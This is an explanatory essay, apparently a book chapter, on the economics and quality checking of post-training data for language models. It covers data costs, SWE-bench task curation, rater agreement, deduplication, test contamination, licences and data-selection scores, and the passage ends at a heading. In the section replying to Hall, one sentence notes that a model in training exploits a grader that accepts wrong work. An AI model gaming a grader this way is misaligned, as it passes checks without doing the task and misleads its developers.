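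Some people conclude that human data has become the main cost of making a model. In *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, Zhu and Kang compared the combined 2024 revenues of large data-labelling companies with the computing cost of the final training runs of six well-known models. The revenues were 3.1 times as large. They also estimate that the 140,000 samples used in MiniMax-M1's reinforcement learning would cost $14 million at $100 each, compared with about $500,000 for computing. For SkyRL-SQL, a model that writes database queries, they value the 600 examples at $60,000, compared with $360 for computing.

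The first comparison sets the labelling companies' total revenue, from all customers and for all purposes, against the cost of a short list of final training runs. It omits failed runs, experiments and every other model the customers trained. The two examples depend on Zhu and Kang's assumed price of $100 per item, which they say applies to items labelled by people, not to those distilled from another model. They argue that their conclusion would hold even at $10 per item. The arithmetic is correct, but a program or a model can produce many reinforcement-learning problems for less than that.

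The comparison is also out of date for the largest developers. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) reproduces an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training and reinforcement learning rose from 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing in early 2024 to 55% in late 2026, while pretraining fell from 67% to 7%.

Spending on human data has grown too, but apparently not as much. Mercor earned $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from developers of foundation models, and it expected to be selling at a rate of $2.8 billion a year by December. Anthropic alone plans to spend up to $567 billion on computing, according to its stock-market filing (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). Even spread over twenty years, that would be $28 billion a year. If 55% of it went to post-training,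 that would be more than five times the annual sales Mercor expects from all its customers. This is only a rough check, because Mercor has several competitors and Anthropic's plans extend well into the future, but it makes it unlikely that human data still costs the leading companies more than post-training compute.

For a small developer, Zhu and Kang are probably right. Ten thousand tasks like Katya's would cost about $2 million, several times the estimated computing cost of Olmo 3's post-training. Mercor wants to sell to such developers. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, its chief executive, Foody (2026), advises companies to start from a capable open model and offers to supply the data and evaluation. He has an obvious interest in claiming that data is what they lack, but investors have valued Mercor at $20 billion on much the same reasoning. Osawa reports in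 *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* that the company also plans an office in Asia to sell to Chinese developers. Those developers supply most of the world's open weights and may soon buy more of their data from Mercor, an American firm.

Chinese developers have become more careful about buying data, 虎嗅网 reports. They now train with and without a purchased dataset to see whether it helps, and have blacklisted suppliers whose data turned out to be messy.

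### Should open projects spend most of their compute on data?

Open projects rarely have $2 million for experts, but they can use compute to filter data and generate more of it. In the 2026 position paper *Open LLM Projects Should Allocate More Compute for Data Than Training*, Idahl argues that they should devote at least 80% of their development compute to this. Most now use the vast majority for training runs. Idahl cites reports that better data makes training six to nine times as efficient, and adds that a good dataset can serve several generations of models, while a model is often out of date within months.

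The efficiency figures alone support the 80% only weakly. Let C be a project's total compute, s the share it spends on data, and g the resulting gain in efficiency. The project then gets as much out of its training as if it had spent

E = (1 − s) × g × C

on training with the old data. At s = 0.8, a gain of six gives E = 1.2C and a gain of nine gives 1.8C. Below a gain of five, the project would have done better to leave its data alone. And if it could get a gain of four by spending half its compute on data, E would be 2C, which is better than either. The case for 80% requires that the last part of the data budget still brings large improvements, and returns to that kind of work usually diminish.

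The better argument is that data can be reused. A project that pays for the data once can put all of its next model's compute into training and still get the data's full benefit. If it publishes the data, other projects get that benefit for free, as Amazon's team did. But some post-training data goes out of date almost as fast as models do, especially model-written answers and reinforcement-learning problems that are too easy for newer models.

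Data is not always what an open project lacks. Olmo 3 improved considerably when Ettinger and colleagues extended its reinforcement learning on the same problems. The extra training took about 113,000 GPU-hours, which a project following Idahl's advice might have used for data instead.

Lambert expects computing power to become a larger obstacle. He compares complete post-training today with pretraining at the beginning of 2023, when pretraining was moving out of reach of most researchers. This is partly because the tasks have become longer. In a Microsoft chart he reproduces, a typical attempt at a mathematics or science problem takes seven minutes, while a typical software-engineering attempt takes 93 minutes and 249 exchanges between model and tools. The model must make many such attempts before it learns much.

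### Documents are plentiful and tasks are not

These long tasks are also the hardest data for outsiders to get. Hall (2026), who works on the fully open Marin models at the non-profit Open Athena, explains why in *There is no posttraining data commons*. People had filled the internet with text for decades before anyone trained a language model on it. Wikipedia's editors, Stack Exchange users and the archivists of Common Crawl, which has saved web pages since 2007, built a huge shared collection for their own reasons. Open developers still take most of their pretraining data from it.

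Hall argues that nothing similar exists for post-training, because pretraining "consumes documents, while posttraining consumes tasks". A model in training has to attempt the same task repeatedly from the same starting point, but when a person does a task, the circumstances change along the way and never recur exactly. So somebody must preserve the parts of a reinforcement-learning task, which Hall calls the world (the setting), the intent (the goal), the tools and the grader.

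In a meeting-scheduling task, for example, the world might be a set of simulated calendars with different permissions, the tools would be commands for reading and changing them, and the grader would check whether the right meeting ended up in the right place. The intent is harder to get right than it looks. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Training agents for real-world tasks with OpenEnv* (2026) describes a collection of such tasks, Calendar Gym, in which agents succeeded about 90% of the time when requests named the exact calendar identifiers, but only about 40% of the time when the same requests described the calendars in ordinary language.

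Software is Hall's one exception. Programmers routinely save every version of their code, record the reason for each change and write automatic tests. SWE-bench, a well-known test of software repair, was an attempt to turn these records into tasks. It collected about 90,000 pull requests, which are proposed code changes, from 12 Python projects. The code before the change would be the world, the linked problem report the intent, and the project's own tests the grader.

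| Step | Left | Why the others dropped out |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests collected | about 90,000 | |
| Candidates | 11,407 | Not accepted by the project, no linked report, or no change to the tests |
| Working tasks (SWE-bench) | 2,294 | Software would not install or run as it once had |
| Random sample for human review | 1,699 | |
| Approved tasks (SWE-bench Verified) | 500 | Vague requests, unfair tests or other serious faults |

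OpenAI paid 93 experienced Python developers for the human review, and they rejected more than two thirds of the sample. OpenAI later audited 138 of the 500 verified tasks because they looked problematic, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them, according to 虎嗅网. That is 82 tasks, or about a sixth of the verified set. The number of faulty tasks among the other 362 is unknown.

If the reviewers had checked all 2,294 tasks and approved the same proportion, about 675 would have passed, and the audit's findings suggest that at most 565 of those would have been sound. That is at most one usable task for every 160 pull requests, even though software has the best records of any field. Hall concludes that making post-training data is more like manufacturing than cleaning up existing material, because much of what a task needs was never written down.

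### Replies to Hall, and open collections of tasks

SWE-bench's yield is probably lower than it has to be for training data. SWE-bench was meant to be a fair test, so it includes only tasks whose intent and grader could be recovered from the record. A developer who wants training data can have a model write whatever is missing, as Amazon's team did for part of Rufus-Air's training. Making tasks can be cheap when models do most of the work. The grader is the weak point, since 93 paid experts let dozens of bad graders through and a model in training will exploit a grader that accepts wrong work.

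Hall's claim also fits some tasks better than others. For reinforcement learning, Amazon's team had about 150,000 problems in mathematics, science, puzzles and programming, but only about 6,000 coding-agent and general tool-use tasks. Filtering accounts for part of the difference. Still, a mathematics problem needs no environment beyond its own text, and its grader only has to compare an answer with the known result, so people can collect such problems much as they collect documents.

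Recht (2026), in *The World Is Something We Make*, attributes much of the progress in machine learning since the 1960s to researchers who shared tasks, code and benchmarks and competed on them openly. He thinks the field abandoned this habit when large language models arrived, but could return to it to build a truly open model. However, the shared benchmarks he describes were mostly fixed sets of examples, which are far easier to store and share than a working copy of a company's software with a reliable grader.

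Hall's colleagues on the Marin project, which runs on non-profit funding, have tried to do without purchased tasks. According to *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026), other new laboratories deal with the lack of good public reinforcement-learning data by buying closed datasets from brokers. Marin instead published everything, including the history of more than 100 post-trained versions of its model Snowball. Feuer estimates that the resulting model is about as good as OpenAI's GPT-OSS and nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weight models of similar size. The lack of purchased tasks can explain only part of that gap, because Marin's base model, training software and computing budget also differ from those behind the leading models.

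Others are now trying to create the commons that Hall says is missing. OpenEnv provides a common format for packaging a task's world, tools and grader so that other people can run it. A research community with partners at several American universities is asking volunteers to contribute tasks based on real model-development projects to its OpenRSI Index. These tasks are expensive to run as well as to build. According to OpenRSI, a single run of its sample post-training task takes 20,864 GPU-hours on Nvidia H100s, or about $42,000 at $2 per GPU-hour. In late November, *My recent talks on the state of post-training & open models* (Lambert, 2026) still listed open reinforcement-learning environments among the research questions vastly underexplored in the published literature.

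## Checking a dataset by reading, rating and auditing it

Some companies test a dataset by training models with and without it, but a small group choosing among dozens of public datasets can rarely afford that. Before training, it can have people rate the examples, look for duplicates and leaked test questions, check facts, and trace licences and sources.

### Ratings, and agreement beyond chance

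Raters judge different things in different projects. OpenAssistant's labellers marked spam and could rate messages on five-point scales, and the first release contains 461,292 of their ratings. Under the guidelines, they were supposed to look up facts and skip a reply if they couldn't tell whether it was accurate. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes an Nvidia dataset of 10,681 prompts with two answers each. Raters scored every answer for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The helpfulness and correctness scores had a correlation of 0.94, so they contain almost the same information.

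A rating is of little use if another rater would have given a very different one. The simplest measure of consistency is the share of items on which two raters agree, but it is misleading when one answer is much more common than the other. Suppose two raters each mark 10% of messages as spam, and they agree on 90% of all messages. If they had marked messages at random at the same rates, they would both have said "spam" for 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of messages and "not spam" for 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%. Chance alone would give 82% agreement. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

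κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. In this example, the raters agree that 85 of 100 messages are fine and 5 are spam, but each also flags 5 that the other accepts. They agree on only a third of the 15 messages that either flagged.

According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), researchers generally accept a kappa above 0.6 and consider one above 0.8 strong. But kappa is not very informative when exceptions are very rare. In *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark for how assistants use what they know about a user's preferences, two annotators agreed on 97.75% of one set of judgements, yet kappa was −0.010. Nearly all the judgements were the same, so the agreement expected by chance was 97.77%. The annotators may have been competent, but there were too few exceptions to test whether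 they could recognise one.

For ratings on a scale, researchers often use a weighted kappa that counts each disagreement by the square of its size, so a gap of four points counts sixteen times as much as a gap of one. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses it for Nvidia's later dataset of 40,476 comparisons, many of them by specialists in science, programming or a particular language. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses it for MultiPref, which has about 10,000 comparisons with four raters each. The last row of the table comes from *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), which uses an unweighted kappa for several raters. Three experts judged each of its 5,651 pairs of research reports.

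| Data | What raters judged | Large disagreements removed | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, first ratings | Helpfulness of an answer | No | 0.47 |
| HelpSteer2, as published | Helpfulness of an answer | Yes | 0.79 |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | Which answer is better | Yes | 0.89 |
| MultiPref | Which answer is better | No | 0.27 |
| Research reports | Which report is better | No | 0.43 |

Filtering partly explains the two highest figures. For both datasets, Nvidia's team collected up to five ratings per item, kept the three closest together, and dropped the item if even those differed by more than two points. Clearer guidelines and better supervision of raters also helped, but the team and its supplier discarded about half of the annotations for HelpSteer2. A high kappa after such filtering shows that the published labels are consistent, but not that a new rater would agree with them.

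### When disagreement is a matter of taste

A low kappa can mean that raters were careless, or that they wanted different things. Zhang and colleagues restored the ratings that Nvidia had removed from HelpSteer2 and found that raters preferred different answers in 24% of its pairs, compared with 39% in MultiPref. They then looked for causes in 50 of these pairs from each dataset, allowing several per pair. Length contributed to 38% of the MultiPref disagreements and 44% of the HelpSteer2 ones, while factual mistakes and other errors contributed to only 14% and 24%. In one pair, a user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer is 356 words long and the other is 53, so sensible people could easily disagree about which is better.

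The experts who compared research reports agreed on 71.4% of their judgements. Their agreement scores were higher for law (0.50) and science (0.48) than for daily life (0.37) and the arts (0.35), which would be consistent with taste explaining much of the disagreement. Ordinary raters may agree less. In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), raters' choices between two answers matched 59% of the time, close to the 63% that Anthropic's researchers reported in 2022.

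A project can distinguish taste from carelessness by giving raters some of the same pairs again later. Raters who disagree with their colleagues but repeat their own earlier choices probably have different tastes, while those who contradict themselves are probably guessing. A filter that removes every disagreement discards differences in taste along with careless ratings. Taking the majority's choice doesn't solve the problem either. When Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on majority labels, the models scored one answer above the other by about as much when raters had disagreed as when they had agreed.

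### OpenAssistant's check on its own moderation

Taste should matter less when raters are looking for hate speech or sexual content. Kilcher and colleagues compared their volunteers' labels for such content with the scores of Detoxify, an automatic toxicity detector, on 115,153 messages in English, Spanish, Russian, French and Italian. Each human label correlated strongly with at least one of the detector's six scores, and each score with at least one label.

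They also checked the moderators' decisions on 74,781 messages, excluding incomplete conversation trees. The 3,422 deleted messages had an average toxicity score of 4.6%, compared with 1.0% for the 71,359 retained messages. For sexually explicit content, the averages were 1.4% and 0.2%. The moderators had evidently removed many of the worst messages, but the detector gave most of the deleted messages low scores, so it could not have replaced the moderators on its own. Kilcher and colleagues suggest that many of these low-scoring messages were inaccurate or badly written, or were acceptable replies to a message that had been removed.

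If the scores behind these averages were accurate probabilities, about 158 of the deleted messages (4.625% of 3,422) and about 705 of the retained ones (0.988% of 71,359) would be toxic. The second figure is probably far too high, because detectors often give harmless text a small score. But the retained messages could still include a few hundred toxic ones, and someone would have to read those with the highest scores to find out.

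### Duplicates

Duplicates waste training time and give some material more weight than the dataset's makers intended. *CuratorKIT* (2026), which describes a toolkit for preparing post-training data, covers three ways to find them. Exact matching computes a short fingerprint, called a hash, for each example and removes examples with identical hashes. It is fast and almost never removes anything by mistake, but it misses duplicates that differ by even one word.

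MinHash finds texts that share most of their wording. It breaks texts A and B into short overlapping fragments and estimates their similarity,

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

which is the number of distinct fragments in both texts divided by the number in either. To do this quickly, it hashes every fragment and keeps only the smallest value for each text. The probability that two texts have the same smallest value equals J, so repeating the process with different hash functions gives a good estimate. A builder might remove one of two examples if J is above 0.85.

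Embedding methods represent each text's meaning as a list of numbers and remove texts whose lists are too similar. They can catch paraphrases, but they may also treat "What is 17 × 6?" and "What is 17 × 9?" as duplicates, even though a model can learn from both.

Exact matching is enough to find many duplicates. In *Tracing the Roots*, Li, Shang and colleagues (2026) examined 83 popular post-training datasets and found that 17 were more than 1% redundant. The worst, open-instruct-v1, was 46.48% redundant because Self-Instruct examples had entered it by more than one route.

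WildChat contains many near-duplicate prompts. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025), a paper on training a model to imitate users, counted seven-word sequences in users' opening messages. One prompt template, with small changes to its contents, appeared in as many as 81,196 conversations. Exact matching would miss most of these. They are real requests but a poor sample of how people normally write, so whether they are a fault depends on what the dataset is used for.

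### Overlap with test questions

A training example that repeats a test question may be a good example, but it makes the trained model's test score overstate what the model learned. The usual filters remove training text that shares a long string with a test question. OpenAI used sequences of 13 words for GPT-3 and strings of 50 characters for GPT-4.

Even careful teams miss exact copies of test questions in their training data. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched Olmo 3's published data and found at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a test made of logic puzzles, word for word in one of the reinforcement-learning datasets. The Olmo team has since corrected this. Copies can also arrive indirectly, through a dataset's sources. Li and colleagues found 37.95% of the mathematics test Omni-Math in the Caco-1.3M dataset,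 whose makers had not added the test themselves but had used sources that contained it.

Reworded questions are much harder to catch. Spiesberger and colleagues used embeddings to find training examples similar to test questions, and a language model to judge whether solving the example would be enough to solve the question. They found such equivalents for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of the CodeForces competition problems they checked. No single standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the equivalents.

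The figure for MBPP is not very alarming, because one of its exercises is to flatten a nested list, which is also covered in many ordinary programming lessons that are worth keeping. But reworded questions can distort scores even when they are rare. In one experiment, Spiesberger and colleagues made them 4 in every 10,000 training examples, a rate they estimated from the Olmo data. Scores on MuSR, a reasoning test, rose by 10 to 11 points even on questions with no reworded version in the training data. In their other experiments, such gains mostly did not extend to related tests, so the models had improved more at the test than at reasoning.

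Publishing a dataset lets outsiders find problems that its developers missed. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) discloses that one of the Soofi S datasets contained paraphrased questions from GPQA, some of them machine-translated into German. Readers of the published data noticed this shortly after the release. The developers had seen nothing unusual during training because the model's score rose slowly, as it would have with real improvement.

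### Checking facts on a sample

None of these checks shows whether an answer is true. Someone has to look that up, and at ten minutes per answer, checking all 69,614 assistant messages in OpenAssistant's first release would take about 11,600 hours. A random sample is enough to estimate the error rate. For a margin of error m at 95% confidence, the number of examples to check is

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²,

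where p is the error rate one expects. The required number is largest at p = 50%, so that is the safe assumption when nothing is known.

| Margin of error | Sample if nothing is known | Sample if about 10% are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ±5 points | 385 | 139 |
| ±3 points | 1,068 | 385 |
| ±1 point | 9,604 | 3,458 |

The size of the dataset hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample. Checking 385 answers would take about 64 hours, which even a small group could manage.

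Published error rates for instruction datasets seem to be rare. The Self-Instruct team checked 200 examples and found that 58% had acceptable answers. With a sample that small, the true share was probably between 51% and 65%. More recent error rates are mostly for tests. *From KMMLU-Redux to KMMLU-Pro* (2025) reports faults in 7.66% of KMMLU, a set of Korean exam questions, including unclear wording and questions that give away their answers. For *XDomainBench* (2026), a test of scientific reasoning, six doctoral students read half of the dataset and found problems in only 0.4%. The two rates are not directly comparable because the checkers were looking for different faults. Checkers also miss faults, as the later audit of SWE-bench's approved tasks showed.

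Small samples often miss rare but serious faults. If 50 of OpenAssistant's assistant messages gave dangerous medical advice, a random sample of 385 would miss all of them about three times out of four. Searching for medical questions would be a better way to find them. An error rate also doesn't measure how much the errors harm training, since s1 succeeded despite being trained on partly wrong solutions.

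### Licences and origins

A company may still be unable to use a dataset that passes all these checks, because it has no permission to train on it. In *The Data Provenance Initiative*, Mahari, Chen and colleagues (2023) audited 1,858 datasets from 44 widely used fine-tuning collections. For each dataset, they gathered the licences mentioned on GitHub, Hugging Face and other sites, and looked for one that the dataset's creators had applied to the data itself. They recorded whether it allowed commercial use, required attribution, or required adapted versions to keep the same terms. If a dataset had several licences, they applied the strictest conditions.

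The hosting sites listed no licence for 69% to 72% of the datasets, and the audit reduced that share to about 30%. Hugging Face's label was too permissive for 27%, often because someone had apparently mistaken a project's code licence for its data licence.

Licence labels on datasets are still unreliable. For *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) checked 1,015 datasets labelled with the permissive MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD licences. These licences require anyone who passes on the material to include the licence text, but 96.5% of the datasets lacked it.

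Licence conditions also disappear as people reuse data. In *Don't Trust the Label*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026) followed 232,270 chains from a dataset to a model trained on it and then to an application. In 62.3% of the chains, at least one of the three had no declared licence. In some of the chains where all three had one, the dataset's licence required people to keep the same terms, as Dolly's does. That requirement survived to the application in only 4.7% of those cases. The study could include only models whose makers name their training data, about 7% of those on Hugging Face, and nobody knows whether the rest are better or worse.

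To check whether whoever licensed a dataset had the right to do so, an auditor has to find out where the text came from, because the licence label cannot establish this. Books3, a collection of 196,640 pirated books, circulated under the MIT licence. Li and colleagues had language models read the papers and project pages for their 83 datasets, identify the sources, and repeat the process for each source. This produced a graph of 430 datasets with 971 links. The method can reveal a shared origin even after someone has rewritten the text, but it misses sources that nobody documented, such as the ChatGPT answers that some OpenAssistant volunteers pasted in.

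The family tree also suggests that public instruction data is growing less than the number of new releases would indicate. It contains 41 general-purpose datasets from 2024 that can't be traced to an earlier dataset, but only five from 2025. The real decline is probably smaller, because the search started from datasets that were already popular, and other projects had had little time to build on the newest ones. A builder who combines several recent datasets may still be getting the same material more than once.

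## Quality scores that need no training run

Reading and auditing a dataset can reveal its faults, but not how much a model would improve by training on it. Quality scores are meant to estimate that improvement in advance. *DataPrep-Bench* (Liang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) defines data quality in this sense, as training utility rather than as clean or fluent text. Some scores only require running an existing model over the data. Others need one short training run first, but none requires training a full model on each candidate dataset.

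| Score | What runs on each example | Training beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Length | A word count | None |
| Perplexity | A language model, once | None |
| Instruction-following difficulty, original version | The model to be trained, twice | 1,000 examples |
| Instruction-following difficulty, Superfiltering version | A very small model, twice | None |
| Rating, as in AlpaGasus | A large assistant, which writes a number | None |
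| Rating, as in Deita | Two 7-billion-parameter scorers | Six versions each of 2,000 examples |
| Reward-model score | A published reward model, once | None |
| Gradient influence (LESS) | A gradient calculation at four checkpoints | 5% of the dataset |
| Diversity (Vendi score) | An embedding model, then one calculation for the whole set | None |
| One-example prompt | A language model, once per test question | None |

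Most of these scores apply to single examples. Their developers usually tested them by training one model on the highest-scoring few percent of a dataset and another on the whole dataset or a random sample. This shows whether a score is useful for picking good examples within a dataset, but not whether a builder can choose between datasets by comparing their average scores.

### Length and other counts

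The quickest scores to compute have an explicit formula, such as the number of words in an answer or the variety of its vocabulary. *Unleashing the Power of Data Tsunami* (Qin, Yang and colleagues, 2024) calls them hand-crafted indicators. A builder can keep the examples that score above a threshold or within a range of percentiles. Counting takes almost no compute, but the builder has to assume that longer or more varied text is more useful for training.

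In *What Makes Good Data for Alignment?*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2023) compared several such scores with their own method, Deita. They built a stronger pool of about 300,000 examples, mostly conversations with ChatGPT and instructions that ChatGPT had made harder, and a weaker pool of 100,000 from Alpaca, Dolly, OpenAssistant and FLAN. For each score, they trained LLaMA 13B on the 6,000 highest-scoring examples and tested it on MT-Bench.

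| How they chose the 6,000 examples | Stronger pool | Weaker pool |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 5.84 | 4.93 |
| Longest instructions | 5.89 | 4.00 |
| Longest answers | 5.94 | 5.65 |
| Highest perplexity | 4.06 | 1.89 |
| Highest instruction-following difficulty | 5.91 | 2.46 |
| Deita's complexity score | 6.27 | 5.57 |
| Deita's quality score | 6.19 | 5.67 |

In the weaker pool, choosing the longest answers worked almost as well as using Deita's quality score, which requires a trained scorer. This may be partly because MT-Bench is graded by GPT-4, which tends to give higher scores to detailed answers. Length can also rank a wrong answer above a right one. If someone asks for the capital of Australia, "Canberra" is a complete answer, but a 400-word essay arguing that it is Sydney scores 400 times as high.

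### Perplexity

Perplexity, used as a quality score, measures how poorly a model predicts the answer when given the instruction. Builders who select examples with high perplexity assume that a model learns most from text it cannot yet predict. Calculating the score takes one pass of the model over each example, without generating text.

In the test above, selecting by perplexity was far worse than choosing at random, and Liu and colleagues found that the examples it picked typically had very short answers. Short answers tend to have higher perplexity because they contain fewer predictable words to lower the average loss. Suppose a model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.05 whether the answer is that one word or a full sentence. The one-word answer has a loss of 3.0 and a perplexity of 20. In "The capital of Australia is Canberra", the model might give each of the other five words a probability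 of 0.9. The average loss is then (5 × 0.105 + 3.0) / 6 ≈ 0.59, and the perplexity is only 1.8.

### Instruction-following difficulty

An answer can also be hard to predict because of its own content, for instance if it contains rare names, whatever the instruction was. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *From Quantity to Quality*, tried to remove this effect by measuring the loss on the answer A twice, with the instruction Q in front of it and without. Their score, instruction-following difficulty (IFD), is the ratio of the two:

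IFD = loss(A | Q) / loss(A)

If the loss on an answer is 2.0 on its own and 1.2 after the instruction, the IFD is 1.2 / 2.0 = 0.6, so the instruction reduces the loss by 40%. A low ratio means the model can already use the instruction to predict the answer. Li and colleagues select examples with high ratios, assuming the model will learn the most from them, but discard any with a ratio above 1. Extra context normally makes text easier to predict, so if the instruction makes the answer harder to predict, the two probably don't match.

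The method first needs a short training run, because a base model may not yet treat an instruction as a request. The method groups the instructions into 100 clusters by meaning and trains the model for one pass on 1,000 examples, ten from each cluster. The resulting model then scores the whole dataset.

A LLaMA 7B trained on the top 5% of the Alpaca data beat the official Alpaca model, which was trained on all of it. Human judges preferred its answers on 49 of 100 prompts and the official model's on 26, with 25 ties. It also scored higher on AlpacaEval (34.7 against 26.5) but lower on MMLU (36.5 against 41.7). The selection therefore improved the model's answers as people judge them but made it worse at exam questions, as in the imitation experiments of the same year.

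The cut-off at 1 is a weak point, since a pair with a ratio of 0.99 ranks among the best examples and one with 1.01 counts as faulty. Suppose someone asks for three fruits and the dataset's answer describes how to repair a bicycle. The instruction still indicates that the answer will be in ordinary English prose, so it might lower the loss from 2.0 to 1.96. The ratio would be 0.98, and this useless pair would be among the first selected.

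Wrong answers can also score higher than right ones, because a model that can answer the question gives the wrong answer a low probability. For example, adding the question "What is 17 × 6?" might reduce the loss on "102" from 4.0 to 0.4, a ratio of 0.1, but reduce the loss on the wrong answer "112" only from 4.0 to 3.2, a ratio of 0.8.

Deita reports very different results for IFD, which did much worse than random selection on the weaker pool that includes Alpaca. It describes taking the highest-scoring examples and doesn't mention the cut-off at 1. If Deita left out the cut-off, it would have selected the mismatched pairs first.

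Researchers still use and modify the IFD score. *Quality over Quantity* (2026) applies it to examples of Verilog, a language for designing chips, and discards every pair with a ratio of 1 or more. This threshold is attractive because nobody has to tune it. *T-SHIRT* (2025) modifies the score to count only selected tokens of the answer, and includes an example that ordinary IFD rates highly but the new version does not.

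### Superfiltering

The original version of IFD takes a lot of compute because the model being trained also does the scoring. In *Superfiltering*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), largely the same team, tested whether a much weaker model could do the scoring instead. They used GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, to choose data for LLaMA 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. They also dropped the preliminary training.

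The idea works if the same examples are difficult for small and large models. The IFD rankings from GPT-2 and LLaMA 2 7B had a correlation of 0.68 on Alpaca and about 0.8 on two other datasets. Agreement was much lower among the top-ranked examples, which are the ones that matter for selection. Only 28% of the examples in GPT-2's top 5% for Alpaca were also in LLaMA 2 7B's top 5%, though chance alone would give 5%.

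The researchers also compared their method with three others, training LLaMA 2 7B on 5% of Alpaca each time and having GPT-4 judge the answers. The score for each comparison is 1 + (wins − losses) / prompts, so a score above 1 means Superfiltering won more often than it lost.

| Method | Time to score Alpaca (minutes) | Superfiltering's result against it |
|---|---|---|
| Superfiltering (GPT-2) | 8 | |
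| ChatGPT's ratings | 120 | 1.028 |
| IFD computed by LLaMA 2 7B | 161 | 0.853 |
| Reward model | 1,400 | 1.280 |

Using the larger model for IFD gave better results but took 20 times as long. The difference from ChatGPT's ratings is too small to be very meaningful. Human judges preferred the Superfiltering model to one trained on all of Alpaca by 50 prompts to 32. On a version of Alpaca with GPT-4's answers, the result was almost even, at 49 to 46, so the selection saved training time there without clearly improving the model.

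Superfiltering also changed the formula. It divides perplexities instead of losses, as does *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026), whereas the Verilog study uses losses. Both versions equal 1 at the same point, but they can rank examples differently:

| | Loss with instruction | Loss without | Ratio of losses | Ratio of perplexities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example A | 1.2 | 2.0 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
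| Example B | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.74 |

The ratio of perplexities depends only on the difference between the losses (e^(1.2 − 2.0) ≈ 0.45), so it is close to 1 when both losses are small. Published IFD values are comparable only if they were computed with the same formula.

Scoring with a tiny model also adds errors. If GPT-2 cannot model a programming language or writing system, the instruction will hardly help it predict the answer, and a simple exercise may look as difficult as an advanced one.

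### Ratings by a language model

Unlike the scores so far, a language model's rating can take the truth of an answer into account. In *AlpaGasus*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) showed ChatGPT each instruction in Alpaca with its answer and asked it to rate the answer's accuracy from 0 to 5. They told it to write the number on the first line and then explain it, avoiding any bias. The explanation cannot improve the rating, because the model writes it after the number.

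Of the 52,002 pairs in Alpaca, 9,229 had a rating of at least 4.5. Human judges preferred the answers of a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA trained on only these pairs for 63 of 160 prompts, and those of the same model trained on all of Alpaca for 33. The smaller dataset slightly raised scores on three standard tests but lowered MMLU from 47.9 to 46.1.

ChatGPT's scores were too coarse to distinguish among more than half of the pairs in the dataset. It rated in steps of half a point, and about 39,000 pairs received at least 4.0, so roughly 30,000 must have received exactly 4.0. Applying the same threshold to every example also changed the dataset's balance of subjects. The filter removed 88% of the programming examples, compared with 82% of the dataset as a whole. Only 85 of 718 programming examples were left, and the resulting model had no advantage in programming.

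Filtering cut the training time for the 7-billion-parameter model from 80 minutes to 14, and the estimated cost from $27.31 to $4.78. But Superfiltering reports that rating Alpaca with ChatGPT took 120 minutes, longer than the 66 minutes saved. The ratings save time overall when several people use the selected data or when the model is larger.

### Deita

Liu and colleagues found that when ChatGPT rates examples one at a time, it tends to give similar and excessively high scores. In one test, it gave four answers of different length and detail exactly 4.5 each. Deita gets finer distinctions by having it compare versions of the same example:

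1. Take 2,000 examples from Alpaca and have ChatGPT rewrite each instruction five times, making it more complex each time.
2. Show ChatGPT all six versions together and have it rank and score them.
3. Train a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA to predict these scores from an instruction alone.
4. Do the same with answers, having ChatGPT improve each one five times, to get a second model that scores quality.
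5. Multiply the complexity and quality scores of every example in the large pool, and sort the pool by the product.
6. Go down the list, taking each example unless it is too similar to one already taken.

For step 6, they compare embeddings and set a threshold of 0.9. (They call the measure a distance and accept examples below the threshold. That rule would favour near-duplicates if the measure really were a distance, so they must mean similarity.)

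LLaMA 13B scored 6.46 on MT-Bench after training on 6,000 examples chosen this way from the stronger pool, compared with 5.84 after training on a random selection. Training on 3,000 chosen examples gave results comparable to training on the whole pool. Performance eventually fell as the researchers selected more examples, which they took as a sign that even a good pool contains a limited amount of useful data.

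The scorers may have learned to reward elaborate wording. In one of the paper's own examples, a request for a birthday wish for an animal lover received a complexity score of 1. A rewritten version received 6, largely for asking for a "sincere and introspective birthday greeting" for someone with an "enduring fondness" for some "species of fauna". The rewrite asks for a little more, but most of the added difficulty is in the vocabulary. A scorer trained on such pairs would probably rate a pompous request above a short, hard one, such as proving that there are infinitely many primes.

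Long conversations have an advantage too, because a conversation's complexity score is the sum of the scores of its turns. Ten trivial requests that score 2 each add up to 20, more than three times the score of that elaborate birthday request.

Training a small scorer to imitate a large rater is now a common way to save money. Liang and colleagues list several other such scorers, including one trained on Llama 3's ratings of how educational a text is and one that scores writing style, required expertise, factual content and educational value separately.

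### What a high rating can hide

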